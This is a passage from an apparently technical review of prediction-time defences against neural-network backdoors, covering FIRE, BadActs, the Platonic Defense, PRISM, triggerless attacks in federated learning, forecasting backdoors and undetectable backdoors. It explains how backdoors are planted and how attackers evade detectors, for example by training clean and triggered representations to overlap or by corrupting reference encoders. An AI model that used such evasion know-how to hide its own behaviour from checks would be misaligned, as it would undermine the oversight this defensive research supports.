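FIRE's dependence on the detector is a more serious limitation. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, average recovery at the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 68.5% when 20% of the flagged images were clean. But in the earlier example of a service with a million queries, more than 99% of flagged queries were clean. The average flagged activation would then contain less than 1% of the trigger's shift, so FIRE would have almost nothing to subtract.

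FIRE could also cause errors on falsely flagged images, because it looks for a depth at which the prediction changes, and any change to a correct prediction makes it wrong. Ahlers and colleagues don't report clean accuracy with FIRE running, and they didn't test an adaptive attack.

### Clipping each unit or removing a direction

Clipping treats each unit separately, so it can miss a shift spread over many units. Suppose every activation has a standard deviation of 1 and the trigger causes a total shift of length 10. If the whole shift falls on one unit, that unit's activation clearly leaves its normal range. If the shift is spread evenly over 100 units, each activation moves by only 1, because $\sqrt{100 \times 1^2} = 10$. On average, only about two more units then leave their three-standard-deviation ranges, which would be hard to notice among the 25 or so that leave them even without the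 trigger.

The change along the direction of the shift is still 10, though, which is ten standard deviations if the units vary independently on clean inputs. Subtracting the average shift would remove this change completely.

Subtracting the average shift fails when triggered inputs don't share the same shift. If half of them shift unit 1 by 10 and the other half shift unit 2 by 10, the average shift is 5 on each unit. The table shows how much of the shift would remain after subtraction on inputs whose clean activations are close to average.

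| Shift caused by the trigger | After clipping at three standard deviations | After subtracting the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on one unit | 3 | 0 |
| 1 on each of 100 units | 1 on almost all of them | 0 |
| 10 on unit 1 or on unit 2, depending on the input | 3 on the affected unit | 5 on the affected unit, −5 on the other |

BadActs can use intervals narrower than three standard deviations. Narrower intervals remove more of a spread-out shift, but they also remove more of the normal variation between clean inputs.

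There is good evidence that many image backdoors have a common direction. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed one from known triggers in 33 backdoored models. Adding it to clean images at a single layer made the models predict the target class 93.7% of the time on average. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the true label only 53.8% of the time, although they didn't tune the strength of the subtraction. A fixed direction was less effective in the early layers for triggers that vary between images.

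A direction estimated for one trigger may not work for another. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes the direction in a similar way and describes it as specific to the model and the trigger. FIRE would face this problem if two attackers used different triggers at the same time, since it averages all flagged images together.

How the attacker planted the backdoor may also matter. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. For a rare-word trigger planted by relabelling examples, 35 of the 60 most influential features became strongly active only when the backdoored model received a trigger. When the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, there were only 10 such features, along with 26 mixed features that were often used for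 ordinary inputs too. Limiting a mixed feature is more likely to harm clean predictions. If the same pattern holds in vertical federated learning, clipping would be a poor choice for the insurer, because the wearable maker can only poison examples with correct labels.

### When the trigger has overwritten the evidence

Neither method can restore information that is no longer in the activations. To see why, suppose the trigger replaces a share $b$ of an activation $r$ with a fixed value $t$, as in the earlier formula for pixels. If $\bar{r}$ is the average clean activation, the average shift is $b(t-\bar{r})$, and subtracting it gives

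$$(1-b)\,r + b\,t - b(t-\bar{r}) = (1-b)\,r + b\,\bar{r}.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the repaired activation keeps 90% of this input's difference from the average. With $b = 1$, every input gets the same average value. Clipping is no better in that case, because it replaces every $t$ with the same limit.

VILLAIN adds a pattern to the wearable maker's embedding, so an insurer that knew the pattern could subtract it and recover the original embedding exactly. But if the wearable maker sends the same invented embedding for every applicant it wants approved, the insurer can't use subtraction to tell which of them are runners.

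A backdoored model can also discard evidence that the trigger left intact. Zeng and colleagues found a feature whose activation in the backdoored model averaged 13.0 on clean texts but 0 on triggered ones. In a clean model, it averaged 14.9 on the same triggered texts, so the evidence was still in the text. Adding back the average loss of 13 would give every triggered text the same value, even if the feature had originally been strong in some and weak in others.

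Repairing an earlier layer can prevent this kind of loss, because later layers then recompute their activations from evidence that is still present. Ahlers and colleagues similarly conclude that repair works best at the earliest layer where the trigger produces a stable shift, before later layers discard the image's content. Repair can't help when a sticker hides the number on a speed-limit sign, because the number never reaches the first layer.

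Karayalçin and colleagues also removed the backdoor direction permanently from the models' weights. This reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, but the models classified only 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82.0% of clean ones. They attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger distorting the image.

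## Comparing a suspect encoder with trusted encoders

An insurer that receives a bad embedding from one supplier can try to rebuild it from the other suppliers' embeddings, but this doesn't work when a single backdoored network produces the whole embedding. For example, a photo company might download an encoder that someone else trained on unlabelled images, then train its own small classifiers to sort the embeddings into classes such as church and truck. If the encoder has a backdoor, a sticker on a photograph of a church can make it produce an embedding typical of a truck. Every number in that embedding may be wrong, so the company can't use some of them to correct the rest.

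The photograph still shows a church despite the sticker, and other encoders can recognize the church. BackdoorIDS examines only the suspect encoder, masking more and more of the image until the embedding changes abruptly. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) instead compares the suspect encoder's embedding with those that trusted encoders produce for the same image.

### Why independent encoders agree

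Comparing which images each encoder places close together makes more sense than subtracting one encoder's embedding from another's, because encoders use different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. If one encoder places a church near a castle and far from a truck, another will probably do the same.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are becoming more alike in this sense, even when some learn from images and others from text. They think the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. Chen and colleagues measured how often eight models agreed on an image's nearest neighbours and found substantial agreement across different designs and training methods. Untrained copies of the same networks scored below 0.01, so the agreement comes from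 learning.

Later work suggests that the agreement is more limited. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that more capable models increasingly agree about which items are close neighbours, but that overall similarity shows no such trend once the measure is calibrated. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the agreement between vision and language models reflects broad categories more than fine detail. Chen and colleagues cite this work in support of the hypothesis, although it mostly weakens the case. The findings matter less for their main tests, which use only image embeddings, but they raise the question of whether the defence would detect a small change of meaning.

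### The energy function

Let $z^s$ be the suspect encoder's embedding of an image and $z^{r_1}, \ldots, z^{r_K}$ the embeddings from $K$ trusted encoders, the references. The defence computes a number $E_\theta(z^s, z^{r_{1:K}})$, called the energy, which is low when the embeddings fit together and high when they don't. It corresponds to a probability for the suspect embedding given the references:

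$$p_\theta(z^s \mid z^{r_{1:K}}) \propto \exp(-E_\theta(z^s, z^{r_{1:K}})).$$

To compute the energy, a network first converts all the embeddings to the same length. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then lets them exchange information. If $\tilde{h}^s$ and $\tilde{h}^{r_k}$ are the resulting vectors, then

$$-E_\theta = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(\tilde{h}^s, \tilde{h}^{r_k}) + \beta,$$

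where training sets $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$. The more closely the suspect vector points in the same direction as the reference vectors, the lower the energy.

Training requires clean images but no labels or triggers. In a matched example, all the embeddings come from the same photograph. In a mismatched example, the suspect encoder's embedding might come from a church and the references' embeddings from a bicycle. Chen and colleagues use four mismatched examples for each matched one and minimise

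$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\left[\log \operatorname{sig}(-E_\theta)\right] - M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\left[\log(1-\operatorname{sig}(-E_\theta))\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of mismatched examples per matched one and $\operatorname{sig}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. An energy of −2 makes the network 88% confident that the embeddings match, and an energy of 3 only 5%. This method, noise-contrastive estimation, avoids having to calculate the constant that would make the probabilities sum to 1. At prediction time, the energy serves as the anomaly score.

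### What the two propositions guarantee

Chen and colleagues first consider an ideal energy $E^\star$, equal to $-\log p(z^s \mid z^{r_{1:K}})$ plus any term that depends only on the references. Under mild technical conditions, they prove that its average is higher for mismatched embeddings than for matched ones by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^\star] = I(Z^s; Z^{r_{1:K}}) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, P_{S \mid R})\right].$$

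The mutual information $I$ measures how much the references reveal about the suspect embedding. The other term is the average divergence between the overall distribution of suspect embeddings and their distribution given the references. It can't be negative, so the gap is at least $I$.

If the suspect encoder and one reference each output a normally distributed number with variance 1, and the two numbers have correlation $r$, the gap is $r^2/(1-r^2)$. It equals 4.26 at $r = 0.9$ but only 0.10 at $r = 0.3$, so the comparison depends on redundancy, as rebuilding a participant's embedding does.

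The other proposition turns an average gap into error rates. Let $\gamma$ be the gap for the trained energy, and suppose that the energy's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\kappa$. If the defender sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, the miss rate for mismatched embeddings and the false positive rate are each at most $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$, and

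$$\text{AUROC} \geq 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right).$$

When $\gamma = 6\kappa$, each error rate is at most 1.1% and the AUROC is at least 0.98.

Chen and colleagues note that a bounded energy satisfies the assumption about the tails, with $\kappa$ equal to half the energy's range. But the gap $\gamma$ can't be larger than the range, so it is at most $2\kappa$. The proposition then guarantees only that each error rate is below 61% and that the AUROC is above −0.21, which is true of any detector. A tighter inequality in their proof raises the best possible AUROC guarantee to 0.63. For a useful guarantee, the defender would need evidence that the energies vary much less than their range allows.

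Both propositions are also limited more basically, because they concern embeddings from randomly chosen pairs of images. A trigger that makes the encoder embed a church as a truck creates a mismatch like the one between two random images, but a trigger that swaps one breed of dog for another may not. About 120 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the dataset Chen and colleagues use, are dog breeds, yet two random images both show dogs only about 1.4% of the time. The average gap therefore reveals very little about this kind of attack. The propositions also don't cover a trigger that affects the references, since all the embeddings could then match the same wrong class.

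### Conditional denoising

The energy network can detect a mismatch, but Chen and colleagues train a separate denoiser to repair it. They take a clean suspect embedding $z^s$, add random noise $\sigma\epsilon$, and train a network $D_\theta$ to recover the original with help from the references:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\sigma)\,\lVert D_\theta(z^s+\sigma\epsilon,\, z^{r_{1:K}},\, \sigma) - z^s \rVert_2^2\right].$$

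Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\lambda(\sigma)$ balances the loss across noise levels. Because the loss is a squared error, the ideal output is again a conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[z^s \mid \tilde{z}^s, z^{r_{1:K}}]$, where $\tilde{z}^s$ is the noisy embedding. Subtracting the noisy embedding from the output and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the direction in which the embedding becomes more probable. The repair follows this direction in 20 steps while lowering the noise level.

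Suppose the suspect embedding is a single normally distributed number. The references predict a value $m = -1.8$ with error variance $v = 0.19$, but the denoiser receives $\tilde{z} = 4$. The ideal output is then a weighted average:

$$D = \frac{v\,\tilde{z} + \sigma^2 m}{v + \sigma^2}.$$

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Denoiser's output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.71 |
| 1 | −0.87 |
| 3 | −1.68 |

At low noise levels, the denoiser treats the 4 as reliable and barely changes it, while at high levels it relies almost entirely on the references. Removing a large trigger therefore requires starting the repair with a lot of noise, which also removes most of what the suspect encoder had correctly extracted from the image.

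Chen and colleagues also tried a repair that uses no references, which they adapted from the detector *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024). *DeDe* detects triggers by decoding an embedding back into an image and comparing that image with the input. Chen and colleagues adjusted the embedding of a triggered image to make the decoded image match the input better. For one attack, strong adjustments reduced the success rate from 100% to zero, but the model never classified more than 0.2% of triggered images correctly. Its clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 1.2% or less whenever attack success reached zero. These results don't count against *DeDe* as a detector, which was its original purpose.

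### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used SigLIP2 and DINOv2 as references. The suspect encoders were DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Chen and colleagues attacked DINO with seven backdoors and CLIP with two. They also tried five kinds of adversarial attack, which don't need a backdoor. The table shows average percentages before and after purification.

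| Attacks | Clean accuracy | Attacked images correct | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in DINO | 75.6 → 77.5 | 0.6 → 66.5 | 99.2 → 3.4 |
| Backdoors in CLIP | 52.1 → 64.0 | 0.4 → 54.8 | 98.8 → 0.0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 78.3 → 78.6 | 0.4 → 63.7 | 99.6 → 36.3 |

The recovery rates are high for a task with 1,000 classes. ZIP, which repairs images by blurring and restoring them, averaged 17.4% recovery across the seven DINO backdoors because it did fairly well against two and almost completely failed against the other five. The hardest DINO backdoor for the Platonic Defense was Noisy-Alignment, which still succeeded about 18% of the time.

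Any wrong answer counted as a successful adversarial attack, so the 36.3% is the share of images that the model still misclassified. It classified the other 63.7% correctly, only about 8 percentage points more than the 55.4% that ZIP recovered.

Detection was less impressive. These are average AUROC values, with three existing detectors for comparison.

| Attacks | Platonic Defense | Decomp | Beatrix | DetectCLIP |
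|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in DINO | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Backdoors in CLIP | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

The Platonic Defense never had the highest average, but it was more consistent than the others. A company that knew which kind of encoder it had could pick a better detector and still use the denoiser for repair. Repair can also work when detection is poor. For one adversarial attack, the detection AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, but the denoiser recovered 75% of the images.

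In a separate comparison of training methods, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9999 for one of the CLIP backdoors and 0.9988 for Noisy-Alignment, but 0.95 for each in the main results. The higher figures may come from randomly mismatched images, like those in the training loss. If so, real triggers are noticeably harder to detect than the mismatches the propositions cover.

The repair requires fairly heavy computation. Judging by its published dimensions, the transformer has about 340 million weights, roughly four times as many as the encoder it repairs. A 10-step version runs the denoiser 36 times per image, and the main tests used 20 steps. Some faster versions worked for one CLIP backdoor but recovered only 11.2% of images under Noisy-Alignment.

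### When the references are corrupt

Chen and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and can corrupt the references. They added AIMv2 and VLM2Vec for this test, bringing the number of references to four. The table gives percentages for some of the combinations.

| Corrupt references | Clean accuracy | Triggered images correct | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
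| None | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| AIMv2 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 32.7 | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| DINOv2 and VLM2Vec | 52.7 | 52.8 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 70.3 |
| All four | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

SigLIP2 mattered far more than the other references. Corrupting it alone halved accuracy, and corrupting any pair that included it let the attack succeed at least 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the defence can tolerate two corrupt references if the pair excludes SigLIP2 or is diverse enough, but their results support only the first condition. Adding references helps less if the denoiser relies mainly on one of them.

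The test does not cover an attacker who redesigns the trigger instead of corrupting the references, perhaps by choosing a target class that the references can barely distinguish from the true one. Chen and colleagues focus mainly on image encoders, and they expect that references for other kinds of input, such as audio, might need much more paired training data.

### Auditing a classifier with a vision-language model

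*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a defence that compares answers instead of embeddings. PRISM checks each of an image classifier's answers with a trusted vision-language model, which relates images to text. This is mainly CLIP, which can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of the class names.

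CLIP is often poor at specialised tasks, so PRISM also keeps an average image embedding, or prototype, for each class and updates it as queries arrive. CLIP's score for a class is half its similarity to the class name and half its similarity to the prototype. If the suspect classifier answers $\hat{y}$ and $S^i$ is CLIP's score for class $i$, PRISM computes

$$\Delta = \exp\left(S^{\hat{y}} - \max_{i \neq \hat{y}} S^i\right).$$

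$\Delta$ is above 1 when CLIP gives the classifier's label the higher score. If the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "ship", and CLIP's scores are 2 for "ship" and 5 for "cat", then $\Delta = e^{-3} \approx 0.05$.

PRISM accepts the classifier's answer if $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold for that class, and otherwise returns CLIP's answer. For a class with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and skewness $\gamma$ among the values of $\Delta$, the default threshold is

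$$\tau = \mu + \left(-2+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)\sigma.$$

With $\mu = 6$, $\sigma = 2.5$ and no skewness, the threshold is 1, so PRISM rejects "ship". If CLIP's answers often differ from good answers for a class, the threshold can fall below 1, and PRISM will accept some answers that conflict with CLIP's. A skewness of 1 raises the threshold here to 2.25. Raising the threshold increases false rejections, because PRISM accepts only values above it, although Xu and colleagues say it reduces them. The skewness correction is still sensible, because a distribution with a long right tail has fewer values far below its mean.

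PRISM updates the prototypes and statistics only with answers it has accepted, which makes them harder for an attacker to corrupt. Attack success stayed below 20% even when more than 90% of queries carried a trigger.

These are average percentages for 11 attacks on CIFAR-10.

| System | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect classifier | 92.0 | 96.4 |
| CLIP alone | 86.7 | 0.4 |
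| Average of their scores | 94.7 | 75.7 |
| REFINE, the best existing defence tested | 86.9 | 14.3 |
| PRISM | 93.2 | 0.8 |

Averaging the two models' scores gave the highest clean accuracy but failed to stop most attacks, because a backdoored classifier is usually very confident. PRISM stopped the GCB attack, which uses ordinary images as triggers, 95.6% of the time. GCB succeeded at least 69% of the time against each of the eight existing defences tested. With CLIP as the auditor, PRISM took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, much less time than the diffusion-based repairs.

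An attacker can also target the auditor. Xu and colleagues tested this by writing the name of the target class, such as "Plane", on the images. CLIP alone predicted the target class 60.1% of the time, and PRISM did so 15.6% of the time. The researchers excluded triggers that add visual features of the target class, such as parts of a dog, because these arguably change what the image shows.

Xu and colleagues also tested an auditor with its own backdoor. It caused almost no harm when its trigger or target class differed from the classifier's, but attack success reached 100% when both matched. They consider such a match unlikely because the attacker would have to compromise two separately distributed models.

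### Why not use the trusted model instead?

When a company has encoders it trusts but keeps using the suspect one, the usual reason is compatibility. Its classifiers take inputs in the suspect encoder's coordinates, so switching encoders would mean retraining every classifier with labelled data. The Platonic Defense produces embeddings in the original coordinates and needs only unlabelled images for training.

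But the company could get the same benefit by training a network to translate the trusted embeddings into the suspect encoder's coordinates. The company would need the suspect encoder only to produce training examples. It could then switch that encoder off, so the trigger could no longer enter the system through it. Chen and colleagues don't compare their denoiser with such a translator, or with a new classifier trained directly on the references.

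The results suggest that the suspect encoder adds very little at prediction time. In the test with corrupt references, accuracy was almost identical whether the suspect encoder received a clean image or a triggered one, and fell to zero in both cases when all the references were corrupt. The denoiser apparently relied on the references and not on the suspect encoder, even when the suspect encoder was right. Purification also raised CLIP's clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points, most likely because of the references. DINO and CLIP are general-purpose encoders with strong modern alternatives, so these tests couldn't show much benefit from keeping them. There might be more benefit in keeping an encoder that specialised in medical scans.

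The evidence for keeping the suspect model is better for PRISM, because Xu and colleagues report CLIP's accuracy when it is used alone. The table shows percentages for five of their 17 datasets, with ranges over three attacks.

| Dataset | CLIP alone | Suspect classifier | Change in clean accuracy with PRISM (points) | Attack success with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.4 | 95.5 | −1.9 to −1.6 | 0.8–1.8 |
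| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 25.1 | 97.8 | −5.9 to −0.7 | 0.0–6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 92.9 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 0.0–1.1 |
| Pet breeds | 87.3 | 26.6 | +1.9 to +5.4 | 2.9 |
| STL10 (ten classes of objects) | 97.1 | 64.8 | +26.2 to +33.4 | 0.0–1.4 |

CLIP alone was more accurate than the suspect classifier on 10 of the 17 datasets. Some of those classifiers were weak, however, and a company that paid for its classifier would probably have a better one. Replacing the classifier with CLIP would work much better than using PRISM on pet breeds, where PRISM left accuracy at only about 30%, but it would work very badly on house numbers and traffic signs.

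The auditor is probably less independent of the suspect classifier than Xu and colleagues suggest, because PRISM builds its prototypes from accepted answers, which presumably come from the classifier. CLIP can barely recognise house numbers using class names alone, but with the prototypes it can detect that a triggered 3 doesn't resemble the images the classifier usually labels 7. On traffic signs, removing the prototypes lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 86.1% in tests with two simple triggers. Without any online updates, attack success rose from 1.3% to 32.9%.

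A trusted encoder that helps detect an attack may still be unable to identify the input correctly. When PRISM rejects the classifier's label for a triggered traffic sign, it falls back on CLIP, which correctly identifies only a quarter of signs on its own. The prototypes should improve on that, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often PRISM recovers the correct label, so a car using it might reject the attacker's label and still misread the sign.

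## Triggers that do not look anomalous

Most of the defences so far work only if a triggered input produces an unusual representation somewhere in the backdoored model. This is reasonable to expect, because a photograph of a cat with a trigger on it still shows a cat. Its representation should therefore differ from that of a real truck, even when the model labels both "truck". Researchers call this expectation latent separability, and an attacker who controls the training can try to make it false.

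### Training the representations to overlap

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a penalty to the training objective to make a backdoored classifier represent triggered and clean inputs similarly. They trained a second network to distinguish the two kinds of input by their representations at one layer, and the penalty pushed the classifier towards representations that this network could not tell apart. The trigger was a conspicuous white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of the image.

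The tests mainly covered defences that filter training data. Spectral signatures deletes the images whose representations lie furthest along the main direction of variation in their class. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and deletes the suspicious one. In both cases, the defender then retrains the model on the remaining images. The table shows attack success after retraining for two networks and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and traffic signs).

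| Filter | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0–1.5% | 90–97% |
| Activation clustering | 0–1.9% | 74–96% |

The spectral filter did worse than deleting images at random in three of the four tests. In one traffic-sign test, it kept 1,263 of the 1,844 triggered images and, judging by the published totals, deleted nearly every clean image in the target class. The score still helped distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but it tended to rate the clean ones as more anomalous.

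### What overlap means for a single query

These results apply only partly to prediction time. A filter processes thousands of triggered images together, whereas a prediction-time defence has only one query to examine, which makes detection harder. But the filter must estimate what is normal from contaminated data, while a prediction-time defence often has clean examples for comparison. Tan and Shokri didn't test any defence that scores single queries.

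It is possible to say what would happen if the overlap were good enough. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of the layer's representations for genuine trucks, and $p_t$ the distribution for triggered images that the model labels "truck". For any detector that reads only this layer,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \leq \mathrm{TV}(p_g, p_t),$$

where the false positive rate is the one for genuine trucks. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If it is 0.1 and the defender accepts 5% false positives, the detector catches at most 15% of triggered images, however clever the score.

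Triggered images have to be compared with genuine trucks rather than with all clean images. When the backdoor works, the model labels every triggered image "truck" but gives that label to only about a tenth of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the two sets can't match.

The same limit applies to repair. If genuine trucks and triggered cats have identical distributions at this layer, any repair that uses only this layer returns "truck" equally often for both. A repair that keeps 95% of genuine trucks correct can therefore recover at most 5% of the triggered cats.

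Defenders can best respond by checking where the attacker hasn't hidden the trigger. The white square is still in the pixels, so BDMAE, which masks parts of the image and checks whether the label changes, should still find it. DAN scores every layer, and an attacker can't make clean and triggered inputs overlap completely in the earliest layers when their pixels plainly differ. Hiding the trigger also takes extra training. Tan and Shokri needed 30 passes over the data to defeat the two filters, but 1,000 to resist a defence that prunes units with unusual activations. The adaptive attack on BadActs used a similar penalty and couldn't hide the trigger in every unit either.

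The attacker also has to control the training procedure, which is realistic for someone who publishes a model for others to download, but less so for someone who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset.

### An attack that plants nothing

The wearable maker in the insurer's system has an easier option, because it sends an embedding with every query. It can behave honestly throughout training, record its own embeddings, and later replace a sick applicant's embedding with one typical of low-risk people. *Is the Trigger Essential?* calls this a "triggerless" backdoor attack. The attack exploits the top model's legitimately learned rule that low-risk embeddings indicate low risk. Strictly speaking, it isn't a backdoor, because the attacker adds no hidden rule to the model.

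The assumption that an attack leaves traces in training fails here. Eight of the nine defences in the paper look for such traces or disturb the training in some way, and they had little to detect or disrupt. Four of them, tested on four image datasets, never brought the attack success rate below 77%.

With four participants and one labelled example per class, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CINIC-10. Three attacks that use triggers, including VILLAIN, succeeded less than 12% of the time on the image datasets.

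That gap is weak evidence on its own, because the attackers who used triggers had inferred only about 21% of the CIFAR-10 labels correctly, compared with about 89% in the VFLIP tests, where VILLAIN worked well. The triggerless attack's own success rates are better evidence, and they fall as more honest participants join, to 54% on CINIC-10 with 32 participants.

The substituted embeddings are also somewhat unusual, because the attack scales them up to offset dilution by the other participants' honest embeddings. In the ninth defence, the server records the length of each participant's longest embedding late in training. At prediction time, it replaces any embedding that exceeds that participant's recorded maximum.

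| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with the length check |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 36.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 62.8% |

*Is the Trigger Essential?* attributes the weaker results to the greater variety of embeddings in complex datasets. The threshold is also very lenient. It is the length of the longest of 50,000 clean embeddings, so only about one in 50,000 future clean embeddings should exceed it. A server that could tolerate 1% false positives could set it much lower. Lowering it would help less with only two participants, where the attacker needs little scaling and still succeeded 94% of the time on CINIC-10.

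### Which cross-participant checks still apply

An embedding that looks ordinary on its own can still be inconsistent with the other suppliers' embeddings. Suppose a high-risk applicant's true values are all −1, but the wearable maker sends 1, a typical value for a low-risk person. With $\rho = 2$ and normally distributed data, whether the clinic's value produces a vote in VFLIP depends on the correlation $r$ between the clinic's and the wearable maker's values.

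| Correlation $r$ | Predicted activity | Error | Threshold | Vote against the wearable maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.9 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.91 | No |

Detecting a substituted embedding within the normal range depends entirely on redundancy between the suppliers' data, whereas a planted trigger can be large enough to stand out even when those data are weakly related.

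If the wearable maker was honest during training, VFLIP's stored embeddings are clean, and so are the autoencoder and thresholds that depend on them. In this respect VFLIP is better placed than it was against VILLAIN, and Zhao and colleagues' objection that a real server has no clean reference embeddings no longer applies. But the attacker could still corrupt the stored embeddings if it were willing to cheat during the last pass. That adaptive attack weakened the attacker's own backdoor, a drawback that a triggerless attacker would avoid because it has no backdoor.

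This attack fits CoPur's threat model well, in which training is honest and a few embeddings are false at prediction time. Comparing predicted classes, as VFLMonitor does, could also work if the clinic's and pharmacy's data indicate "high risk" on their own. The detector from Yuan and colleagues looks less promising because it relies partly on differences between the model's responses to triggered and clean inputs, and a typical low-risk embedding should produce a typical low-risk response.

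*Is the Trigger Essential?* questions whether defences should compare participants, arguing that they may collude and that their data and bottom models differ too much for any consistent standard. Collusion is a fair concern, although the paper's own attack involves a single attacker. The objection about differences applies to comparing embeddings directly, whereas VFLIP compares each embedding with a prediction of it. Still, the paper's nine defences include neither VFLIP nor CoPur, so the case for these two rests on reasoning rather than a test.

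### Forecasts have no target class

A trigger can also escape detection because a defence looks for the wrong kind of irregularity. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from classification to time-series forecasting, where a model predicts the next values of many related series, or channels, such as readings from traffic sensors. The attacker overwrites the most recent values in some channels with a trigger, and the model then forecasts the attacker's chosen pattern for those channels.

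Three of the defences, STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC, work at prediction time. TeCo corrupts the input in several ways and compares how easily each corruption changes the prediction. IBD-PSC scales up some of the model's parameters and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The table gives AUROC averaged over three forecasting models, first for a fixed trigger and then for BackTime, which generates a different trigger for each input.

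| Dataset | STRIP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.36 / 0.49 |
| Weather | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.39 |
| Electricity transformers (ETTm1) | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.49 |

Most of these values are close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, but 0.30 is well below it. IBD-PSC was below 0.5 in all six cases. Reversing its score would raise its average to 0.60, above the 0.55 of TeCo, the best method as published. So the trigger has a detectable effect, at least when it is fixed. But a defender without triggered examples cannot know that the score needs reversing, and with STRIP the right direction even differs between datasets.

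One reason for the poor transfer is that a forecast has no target class. A backdoored classifier gives every triggered input the same label, and STRIP depends on that label staying the same when the input is blended with others. In these attacks, the model's forecast is the attacker's pattern added to a recent value of the series, so different triggered inputs get different forecasts. The model also outputs no class probabilities, so STRIP cannot compute an entropy.

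Nguyen and colleagues stress another reason, which they call signal dilution. Their attacks touched only 30% of the channels, while the defences judge the whole input. Suppose the channels' anomaly scores rise and fall together, and the trigger raises the score of each attacked channel by two standard deviations. A score for one attacked channel would have an AUROC of 0.92. The average over all channels rises by only 0.6 standard deviations, which gives 0.66. (If the channels varied independently, averaging would cancel much of the noise and the loss would be smaller.)

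An obvious way to look for these triggers is to score each channel separately. Nguyen and colleagues do this in their defence, which acts during training, and the defence stopped working when they removed the per-channel scoring. They found that poisoned stretches of data were unusually similar to one another in the attacked channels, so a score that flags inputs for being far from the rest would miss them.

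The paper supports the finding with a theorem about a simplified forecaster, which puts an upper limit on the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target. The limit shrinks as the poisoned inputs become more alike, and the paper concludes that successful backdoors tend to form tight clusters. The measurements are stronger evidence for this than the theorem, which shows only that tight clusters help an attack succeed. A more varied attack might succeed as well.

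The defences also slow forecasting. Forecasting 200 traffic samples took 2.5 seconds without a defence, 10 with IBD-PSC, 38 with TeCo and 278 with STRIP. Nguyen and colleagues leave efficient prediction-time defences for forecasting models to future work.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These attacks all beat particular defences, but a better defence might catch them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient algorithm. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

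| | Defender can only query the model | Defender has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to invert) | Certain problems about lattices or hidden structure in random data are hard |
| What no efficient algorithm can do | Find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one |
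| Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

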